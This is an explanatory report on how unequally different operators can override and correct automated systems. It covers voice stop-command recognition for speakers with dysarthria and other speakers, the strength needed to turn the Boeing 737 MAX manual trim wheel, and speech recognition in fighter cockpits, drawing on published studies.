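# Unequal ability of different operators to override and correct AI systems

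## What an override requires and how to measure who can perform one

An override is any human act meant to stop an automated system, reverse what it did or change what it does next. A pilot overrides an autopilot by taking over the controls, a passenger can halt a driverless car with a button, and someone with a robotic arm on their wheelchair may only need to say "stop". The operator, or overseer, is the person who supervises the system and steps in when it goes wrong. The control channel is the means by which an override reaches the machine, such as voice, gesture, typed text, touch, a button or a crank that takes real strength to turn. These channels work better for some people than for others, so two operators can have very different degrees of control over the same machine. A safety case that relies on a human who can intervene may therefore hold for only some operators.

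If a robotic arm halts only when it recognises the spoken word "stop", a person with dysarthria, an impaired control of the muscles used in speech, may be unable to halt it when someone who speaks clearly can. Tests on wake-up words, the fixed phrases that activate a voice assistant, suggest how wide this gap can be. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Voice Wake-Up for Dysarthria*, trained a small detector to pick out ten Mandarin wake-up words, using recordings of people without dysarthria. The detector missed none of the wake-up words from two new speakers without dysarthria, but missed 37% of those from six speakers with it. Everyone spoke in a quiet room, about 20 centimetres from the microphone. The groups were tiny and nobody was trying to stop a machine, so the test measured a gap in recognition. This implies a gap in the ability to stop a machine only where the machine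 depends on a detector of this kind.

### The steps of an override

An effective override takes six steps. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, reach the control and express the command. The system then has to recognise the command, accept that it comes from someone entitled to give it, and act before the harm occurs. Theories of human control make related demands. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, for instance, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) count a malfunctioning stop button as a "pseudo-option". A working button can also be a pseudo-option for a particular person if the override fails at any of the six steps.

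An operator has to notice a problem before they can override a system, and a spoken warning doesn't help an operator who can't hear it. *Design recommendations based on speech analysis for disability-friendly interfaces* (Vigouroux, Vella and colleagues, 2023) lists what seven disabled people in France wanted from an automated home. One of them, a retired pharmacist with a hearing impairment, asked for flashing lights and visual feedback.

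Reaching the control can mean opening a voice channel as well as pressing a button. The same seven people operated lights, shutters and furniture through an Amazon voice assistant, which processes a command only after a trigger word. The assistant missed commands when the speaker said the trigger word too quietly, began the command before the assistant's signal or waited too long after it. For one woman with cerebral palsy, the experimenter opened the channel every time.

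People also differ in how they express a command, even when they read the same one from a script. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026), speakers with dementia read voice-assistant commands more slowly and quietly than other speakers. The speakers in the wake-up test differed in a separate respect, which was whether the system recognised their words.

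Some systems also check whose voice gave the command by comparing it with a stored sample, which keeps a television or a passer-by from triggering the machine. In *A Cascade Architecture for Keyword Spotting on Mobile Devices* (2017), this check cut false triggers by a factor of 5 to 10 while rejecting less than one percentage point more of the owner's genuine commands. The check is less accurate when the owner sounds unlike the sample. *InterBias-SV* (2026) measured equal error rates, meaning the error rate at the setting where the check rejects rightful speakers as often as it accepts strangers. The rate was about 11% on clean recordings and 34% when one recording was at normal pace and the other fast. An operator who blurts out a command in alarm may well speak faster than in the stored sample. Dysarthria made no clear difference in the same tests (33% for severe cases against 32% for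 comparable speakers without it).

An override also takes time. In *Voice-controlled autonomous navigation for smart wheelchairs using ROS-based SLAM*, the chair took 0.8 seconds on average to carry out a spoken command. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, it would travel a little over a metre in that time. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) reports a faster median of 210 milliseconds for a robotic arm. A failed attempt adds a much longer delay. In *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025), a robot's software classified a participant's interruption as agreement, and the robot went on talking. The participant tried again five seconds later, by which time a wheelchair at walking pace would have travelled seven metres.

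An override has to pass every step, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose one operator gets through each of the six steps 99% of the time, given success at the earlier steps, and another does so 95% of the time (both figures are invented). The first operator's overrides succeed 94% of the time and the second's 74%, even though the second operator's results on any single step would not look alarming in a test.

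### Missed stops, false stops and the threshold

A system that accepts spoken stop commands can fail to detect or obey a genuine command (a missed stop) or halt when nobody asked it to (a false stop). The missed-stop rate is the number of missed stops divided by the number of genuine stop commands. False stops can be counted per recording that contains no stop command, or per unit of time. *The 2020 Personalized Voice Trigger Challenge* (2021), for example, compares detectors by the share of genuine trigger phrases they miss at a setting that allows one false alarm per hour.

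The two errors are seldom equally harmful. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) rates an unrecognised stop request as a High hazard, because the robot keeps moving after the patient or radiographer has asked it to stop. It rates an unintended stop, which halts the work and may worry the patient, as Low. This is one reason to be careful with evidence from wake-up words, where designers often add the two error rates together as if the errors were equally bad.

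A detector outputs a score, and the system halts when the score passes a threshold that its designers chose. The puzzle-assembling robot in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) halts on the Korean word for "stop" only if the recogniser's confidence exceeds 0.9. Raising such a threshold reduces false stops but increases missed ones. The same threshold can miss more stops from some operators than from others, because voices unlike those in the training data tend to get lower scores for the same word. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one operator's genuine stops always score above 0.93, while another's are spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.95. At a threshold of 0.9, the system responds to every stop from the first operator and misses two in three from the second. A threshold of 0.8 would catch them all but cause more false stops for everybody.

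Lowering the threshold is also a limited remedy, because it reduces misses at the expense of more false alarms. The detector that Gao and colleagues tested already made more of both errors for speakers with dysarthria, with a false-alarm rate of 16.3%, compared with 1.5% for speakers without it. *Personalizing Keyword Spotting with Speaker Information* (Labrador, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports smaller differences in a detector for "Okay Google" and "Hey Google". Its equal error rate was 0.6% for British speakers, 3.3% for Indian speakers and 3.7% for Americans. Each group's equal error rate is measured at the threshold that balances the two errors for that group, so separate thresholds alone would not close these gaps.

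Not every test finds a large gap. López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, compared Spanish speakers by sex, age and accent at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Their accuracy measure stayed between 0.978 and 0.996 for every group, but they warn that it does not separate misses from false alarms and that the result may not hold at other thresholds. Perhaps more important, the test recordings included nobody aged 20 or under and only one person over 50.

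Where a gap does exist, designers can set a separate threshold for each group, as Jain and Wang (2021) propose for voice-identity checks in *Inclusive Speaker Verification with Adaptive thresholding*. Or they can personalise the detector by adapting it to samples of one person's speech. With three minutes of speech from each speaker, Gao and colleagues cut misses for their six dysarthric speakers to 8.3% and false alarms to 5.6%, though the least intelligible speaker still fared poorly. A later system, described in *Optimizing Dysarthria Wake-Up Word Spotting* (2024), missed only 0.5% of wake-up words in a competition on the same problem. However, *PB-LRDWWS System for the SLT 2024 Low-Resource Dysarthria Wake-Up Word Spotting Challenge* (2024) points out that the competition used recordings without background noise and did not involve live audio.

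### When there is time for a second try

Repeating a stop command can make up for a missed one, but it reduces the risk of failure proportionally more for operators whom the system already recognises well. As an invented example, suppose that a system recognises a stop command from one person with probability 0.98 and from another with probability 0.60, and that there is time for two tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that the system misses both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% for the first speaker and 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% for the second. The second speaker is therefore 20 times as likely to fail on a single try and 400 times as likely to fail on both.

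The 16% figure is probably too low because it assumes that the two tries fail independently. The voice, room and microphone that caused the first failure are usually still there for the second try. If a first miss raised the chance of a second miss from 0.40 to 0.80, the system would miss both tries 32% of the time. If the same voice always failed in the same way, a second try would never help, and the figure would be 40%.

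In the home-automation study, a 19-year-old man with cerebral palsy gave the assistant a command, rephrased it three times without success and gave up on voice. The recognition rate for all participants together was 76%. If each of his tries had independently had a 76% chance of success, all four would have failed about once in 300 sets of four. It is far more likely that his chance was close to zero from the start, as the experimenter could not understand his speech either.

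Larger datasets show the same pattern. *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, 2006) analysed calls by 39 people to a telephone service for train times. The error was 43% on a caller's first correction, 57% on the second and 63% on the third, with a less regular pattern after that. Part of the rise is presumably because only callers who had already failed went on to a third attempt. Part may also come from how people speak after a failure, since 52% of corrections were audibly over-articulated, compared with 12% of other turns, and the recogniser did worse on over-articulated speech. Recognisers have improved enormously since, but retries still fail. In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), a month-long study in people's homes, users retried after 238 errors. The first retry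 solved 107 of them, 88 took further attempts, and in 43 cases the user gave up. A newer approach is for the system to ask only for the words it did not catch, but *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) includes examples in which the recogniser also got the repeated words wrong.

Changing the software does not necessarily change which people it works worst for. *Personalized Korean Lipreading as Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) tested two models that read speech from video of 106 speakers. Nine of the ten speakers hardest for one model were also among the ten hardest for the other. Engineering choices can more easily change how far those people lag behind. The many small detectors compared in *Tiny, always-on and fragile* (2022) generally showed a wider gap between men and women on lower-quality audio.

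For these reasons, a fallback such as a second control channel is more promising than a second try on the same one. The mammography analysis recommends providing voice, screen and manual stops together, with at least one independent of the screen interface. The benefit depends on the channels failing for different reasons. Cerebral palsy, for example, can affect both speech and hands, in which case a button may add less than its designers expect.

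### What averages and word error rates leave out

Suppose that 95 of every 100 users have the 0.98 recognition rate from the example and 5 have the 0.60 rate. The average is 96.1%. A designer using that average would expect both of two independent tries to fail 0.15% of the time. The actual rate across all users is 0.84%, more than five times as high, and about 95% of those failures fall on the 5 users with the lower recognition rate.

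Real averages can hide even more, because people who fail tend to stop contributing data. The man who gave up on the voice assistant supplied 4 of the 146 utterances behind the 76% average. Small tests can also miss people whom a system serves badly. The robot in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) detected its emergency "STOP" in all trials, but there were only three participants. If the system handled one person in twenty's voice badly, a random group of three would include nobody with that problem 86% of the time.

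Most of the published evidence on speech is reported as word error rates, meaning the number of words a recogniser substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words actually spoken. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, calculated this rate for thirteen young men with non-standard varieties of British English, all recorded on good microphones in a quiet room. The average was 9.9%. Nine of the men had rates between 6% and 8.5%, but the full range was 3.1% to 32.4%, and no single feature of their speech, including speed and hesitation, predicted who would have a high rate. So a breakdown by demographic group, though better than one overall figure, can still hide individuals whose speech is recognised poorly.

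Accurate speech recognisers still make more errors for some groups than for others. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers on American speakers who read the same prompts. The most accurate one had a word error rate of 2.8% for white speakers and 8.5% for Black speakers. The ratio between those rates is larger than in much worse systems, which do badly for everyone, so the paper advises reporting the absolute rates as well as the ratio.

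The word error rate, though, is an indirect guide to who can stop a machine, even for one person, because it gives every word the same weight. If an operator says "stop the arm right now" and the recogniser outputs "stop the farm right now", the error rate is 20%, but the output still contains "stop". If it outputs "top the arm right now", the error rate is also 20%, but the arm may keep moving. The rate also counts differences that have no effect, such as "um" for "umm", an example from *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025).

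It also covers only one of the six steps. In *VoiceAlign* (2026), 27% of the commands people gave to an existing voice interface failed. A third of those failures were timeouts, slightly more came from wording the interface did not accept, and the rest were misrecognitions. Even a perfect recogniser would have left about two thirds of the failures.

A direct measure would record, for each operator separately, the share of genuine stop commands that take effect before a stated deadline and the number of false stops per hour at the same setting. Large gaps can be found with few trials. An operator whose stops succeed with probability 0.60 would get through ten in a row only about 0.6% of the time, if the tries were independent. Smaller gaps take more trials to detect, because an operator at 0.90 would pass the same test 35% of the time, and when that happened the test would not distinguish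 them from an operator at 0.98.

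## The Boeing 737 MAX trim wheel and the strength of pilots

Some manual overrides require physical strength. On the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, an electric motor tilts part of the tail. If the motor runs when it shouldn't, the pilots can switch it off and turn a wheel in the cockpit by hand. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 tried this on 10 March 2019, but the wheel did not bring the nose up, and all 157 people on board died. In June 2019 the press reported that regulators were also worried that some pilots, particularly women, might lack the strength to turn the wheel in an emergency.

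### The stabiliser, MCAS and the hand crank

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at the tail. Tilting it raises or lowers the nose, and pilots adjust its angle, or trim it, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The column moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabiliser. Pilots normally trim with a thumb switch, which runs an electric motor that turns a long screw (the jackscrew) to tilt the stabiliser. The trim wheels between the two pilots turn as the stabiliser moves, and a pilot can crank them by hand using a fold-out handle.

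MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, is software that tilts the stabiliser to push the nose down when the wing meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The original version relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on flight 302 and on Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX that crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, published by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020), explains that pilots found the fault hard to contain because MCAS reset each time they released the thumb switch, then pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position, so several pushes could tilt it further than the pilots could counter with the elevator.

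The thumb switch took priority over MCAS, but pilots had to use it in long, continuous presses, because several short ones would not undo the nose-down trim. Boeing had also changed two overrides that pilots knew from earlier 737s (FAA, 2020). On the earlier models, pulling back on the column interrupts a nose-down trim command. The MAX disables this while MCAS is acting, since MCAS is meant to work when the pilots are already pulling back. The earlier models also had one cutout switch for automatic trim commands and another for the pilots' own. On the MAX, either switch cuts off all electric trim. Pilots who wanted to stop MCAS for good therefore had to give up the thumb switch, which takes almost no strength, and rely on the crank. One member of the public told the FAA that it takes 15 turns of the wheel to move the stabiliser by one degree.

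### Why the wheel becomes hard to turn

If the stabiliser is tilted too far nose-down, the pilots have to pull back on the column to keep the aircraft level. This raises the elevator, and the air pushing on the elevator puts a load on the jackscrew that opposes moving the stabiliser back. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, told The Air Current (2019) that the load can effectively paralyse the mechanism. For a given tail position, air loads grow roughly with the square of airspeed, so they are about 2.2 times as large at 340 knots, the aircraft's operating limit, as at 230 knots.

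The pilots' two tasks therefore conflict, because the harder one pulls on the column, the harder the other has to work to turn the wheel. Boeing's 1982 procedures for the 737-200, a much older model, included a workaround called the "roller coaster". The pilots relax the column, which unloads the jackscrew, and crank the wheel quickly while the nose drops. Then they pull up again and repeat. The aircraft loses altitude in the process, and a crew that has just taken off may not have enough to spare. Boeing had already ranked the technique as the least desirable remedy in a 1975 document. From the mid-1980s Boeing left the detailed instructions out of its training manuals. In later manuals it said only that correcting the trim might take both pilots' effort and that in extreme cases they might have to relieve the air loads first.

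### What the crew of flight 302 tried

The pilots of flight 302 knew about MCAS because Boeing had told airlines about it after the Lion Air crash. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarises the cockpit recording transcript from the final accident report. The crew cut off the electric trim at 05:40:37 universal time, at the first officer's suggestion. Half a minute later, the microphones picked up a sound like the trim handles folding out. Both pilots strained at the trim wheel and said it was not working.

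Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that the automatic throttle had stayed at take-off thrust, partly because of the sensor failure. Airspeed rose from about 305 knots to beyond the 340-knot limit, which FlightGlobal's *Ethiopian crew struggled with manual trim at overspeed* reported may have made the wheel harder to turn. The FAA later attributed the high wheel forces to this excess speed combined with a badly mistrimmed stabiliser. With the wheel stuck, the crew switched the electric trim back on and made two brief nose-up inputs, after which MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

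In comments on the Ethiopian report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued that the crew could have kept the column forces manageable, even after the cutout, by using the thumb switches properly (AIN, 2022). It also criticised the report for not examining whether the pilots understood how airspeed affects the forces on the column and wheel.

Almost no pilot could probably have handled the conditions the crew ended up in, whatever their share of the blame. Both were men, and together they failed to turn the wheel. A 737 captain and former test pilot said in 2019 that a normal person could hardly turn the wheel nose-up with the tail fully nose-down at the aircraft's maximum design speed. When two pilots recreated a runaway stabiliser in a simulator of the previous 737 generation, one held the column back while the other, nearly out of breath, could barely move the wheel.

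The wheel does work in milder conditions. On the night before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They cut off the electric trim and used the wheel for the rest of the flight, according to a Reuters report carried by SABC News.

### The concern about women pilots

The question of unequal strength became public on 19 June 2019 in a Wall Street Journal story, excerpted in Hot Air's *Boeing’s latest 737 MAX concern*. Boeing and US officials had spent weeks studying the trim wheel through engineering analysis, simulator sessions and flight tests. People familiar with the work said regulators were concerned about whether women, who typically have less upper-body strength than men, could turn the wheel in an emergency. The same procedure applied to about 6,300 aircraft of the previous generation, the 737 NG, which have no MCAS but can have a runaway stabiliser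 because of other faults.

The FAA denied that the issue was delaying the MAX's return to service, as HuffPost UK's *Officials Deny Boeing 737 MAX Is Still Grounded* reported. Women in Aviation International's *WAI Letter to WSJ Editor* (2019) objected to the story. The association pointed out that women had flown for major airlines since 1973 and that hundreds were safely flying 737s and larger aircraft. A difference between group averages is a poor guide to any particular pilot's strength, but years of safe flying are weak evidence that pilots can operate a control they almost never use. One 737 pilot told Reuters of trimming by hand only once, in a simulator.

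Regulators had known for years that pilots might need the wheel at high speed. In February 2016 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a certification document, which Reuters found after the crashes. According to the document, the thumb switches might be unable to trim the aircraft fully above 230 knots with the flaps retracted, so pilots would have to use the wheel. FAA specialists had been concerned about whether such a system complied with the rules. Both agencies eventually accepted it, and EASA's reasons were that the conditions were rare and that pilots would be trained. Yet American Airlines' 1,400-page manual for the MAX did not list the conditions in which the wheel might be needed. The agencies were relying on the wheel to make up for the limits of the thumb switches at high speed, even though the wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft goes faster.

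### Force limits and measured strength

14 CFR 25.143 sets the main US limits on how much force an airliner's controls may require in certification tests. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the short-term limits for pitch (nose-up and nose-down control) are 75 pounds with two hands and 50 with one. EASA's *CS 25.143 General* uses the same figures. The US limit for sustained force in pitch is 10 pounds. These limits cover the control column and the rudder pedals, and the table has no figure for the trim wheel.

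In 1973 the FAA's own researchers could find no information about where the numbers came from. By 2019 the best guess was that they came from tests on young male Air Force recruits in the 1950s or early 1960s.

FAA research began to cast doubt on such limits almost fifty years before the MAX returned to service. Karim, Bergey and colleagues (1972), in *A preliminary study of maximal control force capability of female pilots*, measured the greatest force that 25 women pilots could apply to each control. In a follow-up, *Study of Control Force Limits for Female Pilots*, Leeper, Hasbrook and Purswell (1973) tested how long 24 women could keep up a force while flying a modified airliner simulator. The group closely matched the country's active women pilots in age, height and weight. Each woman had to keep the simulated aircraft steady while a weight pulled on one of the controls.

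At the time, the controls of a light aircraft could require a temporary force of up to 75 pounds in pitch, and the FAA took "temporary" to mean up to 20 seconds. Fourteen of the 24 women could not hold even 55 pounds for that long. The curve that Leeper and colleagues fitted to their results gives an average endurance of about 219 seconds at 25 pounds, 63 seconds at 40 and 18 seconds at 55.

The women also differed greatly from one another. With 150 pounds on the rudder pedal, one lasted one second while another reached the test's seven-minute limit. The cockpit's layout caused some of this difference. Shorter pilots put cushions behind their backs to reach the pedals, which left them very close to the control wheel, a poor position for pulling. A different seat or control position might have narrowed the gap.

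*NextGen Final Report* (Beringer, June 2019), the largest study of the current limits, tested about 300 people aged 18 to 69 for the FAA, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of pilots and non-pilots. They sat in a mock cockpit and pushed or pulled each control as hard as they could for three seconds. More than 60% of the women could not reach the short-term force limit on any given type of control, nor could between 15% and 65% of the men, depending on the control.

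The results for women pilots, in pounds, show how far short many fell. Five percent of the women were weaker than the 5th-percentile figure, and half were weaker than the median.

| Control | Short-term limit | 5th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch, one hand | 50 | 17 | 24 | 32 |
| Pitch, two hands | 75 | 20 | 36 | 52 |
| Roll, one hand | 25 | 9 | 18 | 24 |
| Roll, two hands | 50 | 18 | 29 | 44 |
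| Rudder pedal | 150 | 34 | 54 | 91 |

An aircraft could therefore comply with the rule and still require more force than most women pilots can produce. The typical woman in the study produced about 55% as much force on the control column as the typical man. Differences between individuals were even larger. With both hands, the strongest 5% of all participants could pull at least 207 pounds, while the weakest 5% could pull no more than 22.

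None of these studies measured the trim wheel, but they help to explain how it can become too heavy for some pilots or for almost all of them. About 90% of Beringer's participants could pull 20 pounds on the column with their right hand, about 40% could pull 50 pounds and only about 5% could pull 103. Differences in strength therefore matter most between the lightest and heaviest loads. The load on the trim wheel can rise from light to very heavy as speed and mistrim increase. At moderate loads, a stronger pilot may be able to turn the wheel when a weaker one can't. At the extreme loads that the former test pilot described, almost no one can turn it.

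### How the regulators responded

The FAA responded mainly by making it very unlikely that anyone would need the wheel. The new MCAS software compares two sensors and shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts only once each time the nose gets too high, and it can no longer tilt the stabiliser beyond what the pilots can counter with the column. The FAA says pilots can do this "without requiring exceptional pilot skill, strength, or alertness". The agency rejected requests to bring back the separate cutout switches, reasoning that MCAS now turns itself off after a fault and pilots can still use their thumb switches.

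The FAA also assessed the wheel in case a crew still needed it. Engineers calculated the wheel forces at different speeds and degrees of mistrim. Researchers measured the strength of men and women with a range of body sizes. Test crews then flew the aircraft at speeds up to the operating limit, with the stabiliser much further out of trim than any failure of the new MCAS could put it. The FAA concluded that the forces met its safety standards and did not require exceptional strength. It did not change the wheel or adopt a suggestion that pilots pass a strength test every year.

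This conclusion is compatible with the former test pilot's account, which concerned a tail at full nose-down and the maximum design speed, which is higher than the operating limit. Flight 302 had also exceeded the operating limit. But the FAA's reply does not give the highest force the testers measured, the shares of men and women who could produce it, or a number for "exceptional" strength. Without these figures, readers cannot tell how unequal pilots' ability to turn the wheel still is.

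EASA proposed a more precise method, which Boeing adopted, for comparing wheel forces with pilots' strength. FlightGlobal reports that a single pilot "at the lower end of the human capability" must be able to move the wheel with one or two hands. This applies to every mistrim that a failure could cause, unless the failure is shown to be extremely improbable.

The word "single" matters because Boeing's earlier guidance had warned that trimming by hand might take two pilots, as WSVN reported, and one of them may be busy holding the column. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) found the greatest wheel forces acceptable, given the new procedures and training. For one type of failure, the agency relied partly on other authorities' tests because the pandemic had limited its pilots' access to Boeing's simulator. It planned to finish that work after the aircraft was flying again.

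Both regulators also changed what pilots learn. New training covers trimming by hand, and pilots learn from the revised runaway stabiliser checklist that slowing down makes the wheel easier to turn. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2021-0039* (2021) requires training organisations to check that a simulator's wheel is as heavy as it should be, and to stop using the simulator for this exercise if it isn't. The FAA has a similar requirement. If the simulator's wheel were too light, weaker pilots could pass the exercise and find out only in a real emergency that they aren't strong enough.

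### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Strength would have mattered less if the pilots had countered MCAS within its first few pushes, while the stabiliser was still close to its proper position. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would do this. In September 2019 the NTSB criticised this assumption and sent the FAA seven recommendations. In the simulator tests behind the analysis, Boeing had moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it had not simulated the faulty sensor that might trigger MCAS, so the test pilots did not face the alarms that the fault would also set off.

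In the accidents, the false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and the pilots had warnings about unreliable airspeed and altitude at the same time. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers take account of all the alerts a failure could cause when they assume that pilots will respond promptly and correctly. It also asked the FAA to work with human-factors experts on better methods for checking such assumptions during certification. EASA likewise concluded that the alerts had added to the crews' workload and that the crews had not reacted as Boeing had assumed.

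The assumption is also a problem for equal control, because pilots differ in how quickly they make sense of a confusing set of alarms, just as they differ in strength. Regulators tested the revised procedures on airline pilots with high and low levels of experience. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. With the new software, pilots can keep basic control with the column alone.

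The FAA and EASA disagreed about whether to allow one remaining override, silencing a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. Several pilots' unions wanted this step in the checklist. The FAA refused, partly because not all pilots can conveniently reach the breakers from their normal seated position, and partly because a pilot might pull the wrong one. EASA allowed the step because it judged that silencing the shaker would make the workload manageable. It also required coloured caps on the breakers, which make them easier to spot but don't help pilots who have trouble reaching them.

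## Speech recognition in cockpits and air traffic control

Air forces wanted voice control so that fighter pilots could keep their hands on the controls and their eyes outside the cockpit. Without it, a pilot has to press buttons or flip switches and look down at a display to change a radio frequency. The recogniser has to work despite engine noise, an oxygen mask and hard turns. A spoken command takes almost no strength, which might make voice seem fairer than a hand crank, but the recogniser may work better for some pilots' voices than for others.

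Pilots had to train some early speech recognisers on their own voices before using them. This took up to an hour on experimental systems, according to DefenceTalk's *Researchers fine-tune F-35 pilot-aircraft speech system* (2007). The US Air Force flight-tested its first airborne recognisers in the 1980s and concluded that they needed significant improvement before entering service. Later developers turned to speaker-independent systems, which any pilot can use without training them first. This saves time but removes the session in which a system could adjust to a pilot with an unusual voice.

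### Three flight tests of DynaSpeak

DynaSpeak is a speaker-independent recogniser from the research company SRI International, which later tailored it for the F-35 fighter. The US Air Force Research Laboratory evaluated it in 2004 using speech recorded in three aircraft. For *Performance Assessment of DynaSpeak Speech Recognition System on Inflight Databases*, Barry and Williamson (2004) ran the recordings through the recogniser afterwards, so its output had no effect on any aircraft.

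Eleven military and NASA pilots made the recordings in the OV-10A, a twin-engine turboprop. Each sat in the back seat and read commands from a small screen into a helmet microphone. The commands, such as "change radar mode to weather", concerned navigation, radar and displays. The pilots read them in a quiet room, in the parked aircraft, twice in level flight and once at 3 g (three times normal gravity). To sustain 3 g, the pilot in front flew a spiral dive, which left time for only 15 to 20 commands before the aircraft had to climb again.

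The OV-10D recordings came from twelve men, who wore oxygen masks and experienced up to 4 g. The VISTA recordings came from twelve flights in a modified F-16 with American and foreign test pilots, a few of them non-native speakers of English. The pilots used voice commands to operate the aircraft's displays and request flight data, but the recogniser was an older one that had to be trained on each pilot's voice.

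DynaSpeak's best overall word error rates were 1.54% for the OV-10A, 1.13% for the OV-10D and 1.99% for VISTA. These rates were impressive for 2004, but the task was fairly easy because the recogniser only had to choose among phrases in a fixed grammar, built from 35 to 61 words and short expressions. Barry and Williamson point out that people reading from prompts usually speak more clearly than they otherwise would. They also tried 18 combinations of speech model and settings on each set of recordings, and the best rates come from the combination that worked best on that set.

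The averages show little about who might have trouble. The 1.13% figure applies only to men, and the evaluation does not give the sex of the other subjects. It also does not separate native from non-native speakers in the VISTA results, although error rates on individual flights ranged from 0% to 5.6%.

### How much the pilots differed at 3 g

The table shows the OV-10A results for each pilot at 3 g, using the setting with the best overall score. It also gives each pilot's signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of the speech with the background noise. At 0 decibels the two are equally strong, and each additional 10 decibels means ten times as much speech power relative to the noise. The last column gives the share of commands in which the recogniser got at least one word wrong.

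| Pilot | Signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) | Word error rate | Commands with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.1 | 2.17% | 7.6% |
| 9 | 15.2 | 0.36% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 11.7 | 0.38% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 9.6 | 1.00% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 8.9 | 2.14% | 9.0% |
| 11 | 8.3 | 1.09% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 8.3 | 5.71% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 5.8 | 1.43% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.46% | 14.1% |
| 7 | −2.7 | 2.91% | 6.1% |
| 2 | −3.2 | 9.06% | 22.7% |

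Word error rates for the eleven pilots ranged from 0.36% to 9.06%, a 25-fold difference. Noise explains part of it. Pilot 2 had the noisiest recordings and the most errors, while pilots 6 and 9 had clear recordings and very few errors. The correlation between signal-to-noise ratio and word error rate is about −0.66 across all the pilots but weakens to −0.42 without pilot 2, so much of the pattern comes from one person.

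Pilots with similar noise levels could get very different results. Pilots 5 and 11 had almost identical ratios at 3 g, but the recogniser made errors in 13 of pilot 5's 67 commands and only 3 of pilot 11's 66. Pilot 7's recordings were noisier than pilot 5's in four of the five conditions, including the quiet room, yet the recogniser made fewer errors with pilot 7 in all four. Something other than the noise level must have made pilot 5 harder to recognise, perhaps voice, accent or manner of speaking, but the evaluation doesn't describe these for individual pilots.

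The signal-to-noise ratio also depends partly on the speaker. In the same aircraft, it is lower for someone who speaks softly or wears the microphone too far from the mouth. Pilot 7 had the lowest ratio of the group even in the quiet room, while pilot 2's was close to average there and fell sharply only in the dive. An override command fails whether the problem is the signal or the recogniser, but the remedies may differ. A better-fitting microphone might help pilots like these two, whereas pilot 5 might need a recogniser trained on a wider range of voices.

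The recogniser's settings affected pilot 2 far more than the group as a whole. One configuration used the general-purpose speech model and the lowest value of the parameter that balances inserted against dropped words. Its overall word error rate was 2.56%, about one percentage point worse than the best result, but pilot 2's rate at 3 g was 42%, compared with 9% at the best setting.

Even a low word error rate can mean many faulty commands. Averaged across the pilots, about 3% of commands contained an error in the quiet room, 11% in the first level flight and 9% at 3 g, where the commands were shorter. According to a brief notice in Flight Daily News, cockpit voice input must recognise more than 98% of utterances. Only pilots 6 and 9 would have met that requirement at 3 g.

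### What became of voice control in the F-35

SRI and the contractor Adacel adapted DynaSpeak for the F-35, which was to be the first American fighter with speech recognition. The Air Force laboratory recorded six test pilots in flight, looked for phrases the recogniser often got wrong and recommended alternatives. The team wanted an error rate below 2%, and Barry said that acceleration had little effect up to about 6 g (DefenceTalk). Rewording commands is an easy way to reduce errors, but phrases that worked for six test pilots might not work equally well for all the aircraft's later pilots.

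In Speech Technology's *Speech Technologies Take to the Skies in Newest Fighter Jet*, an Adacel executive explained that voice commands would not control critical flight or tactical functions and that pilots could do everything by hand instead. Pilots also had to hold down a switch while speaking, which kept the system from reacting to other conversation but meant that voice control wasn't entirely hands-free.

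Aviation Week's *Lockheed Martin To Test Voice Software* reported that flight evaluations of the software were due in the third quarter of 2009. By January 2012 pilots could use voice to sign in to the aircraft, change radio frequencies and arrange their screens, but not to release weapons. A test pilot told Breaking Defense (2012) that "some of the commands work better than others" and that the system was "not quite there yet".

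The F-35 Joint Program Office's *Cockpit Tour* lists speech recognition among the aircraft's features, but pilots may seldom use it. In Hush-Kit's *What is good and bad about the F-35 cockpit* (2021), an anonymous F-35 pilot wrote that voice input did not work consistently enough under g to rely on, and that they had not met anyone who used it. This is one pilot's experience, without any measurements, and it is hard to reconcile with Barry's remark about 6 g. The OV-10A results suggest one way both could be right. At 3 g, the word error rate was only 2.8%, but about one command in eleven contained an error, and for pilots 2 and 5 it was one in four or five. A pilot might well stop using a control that fails so often, especially when there is another way to do the same thing.

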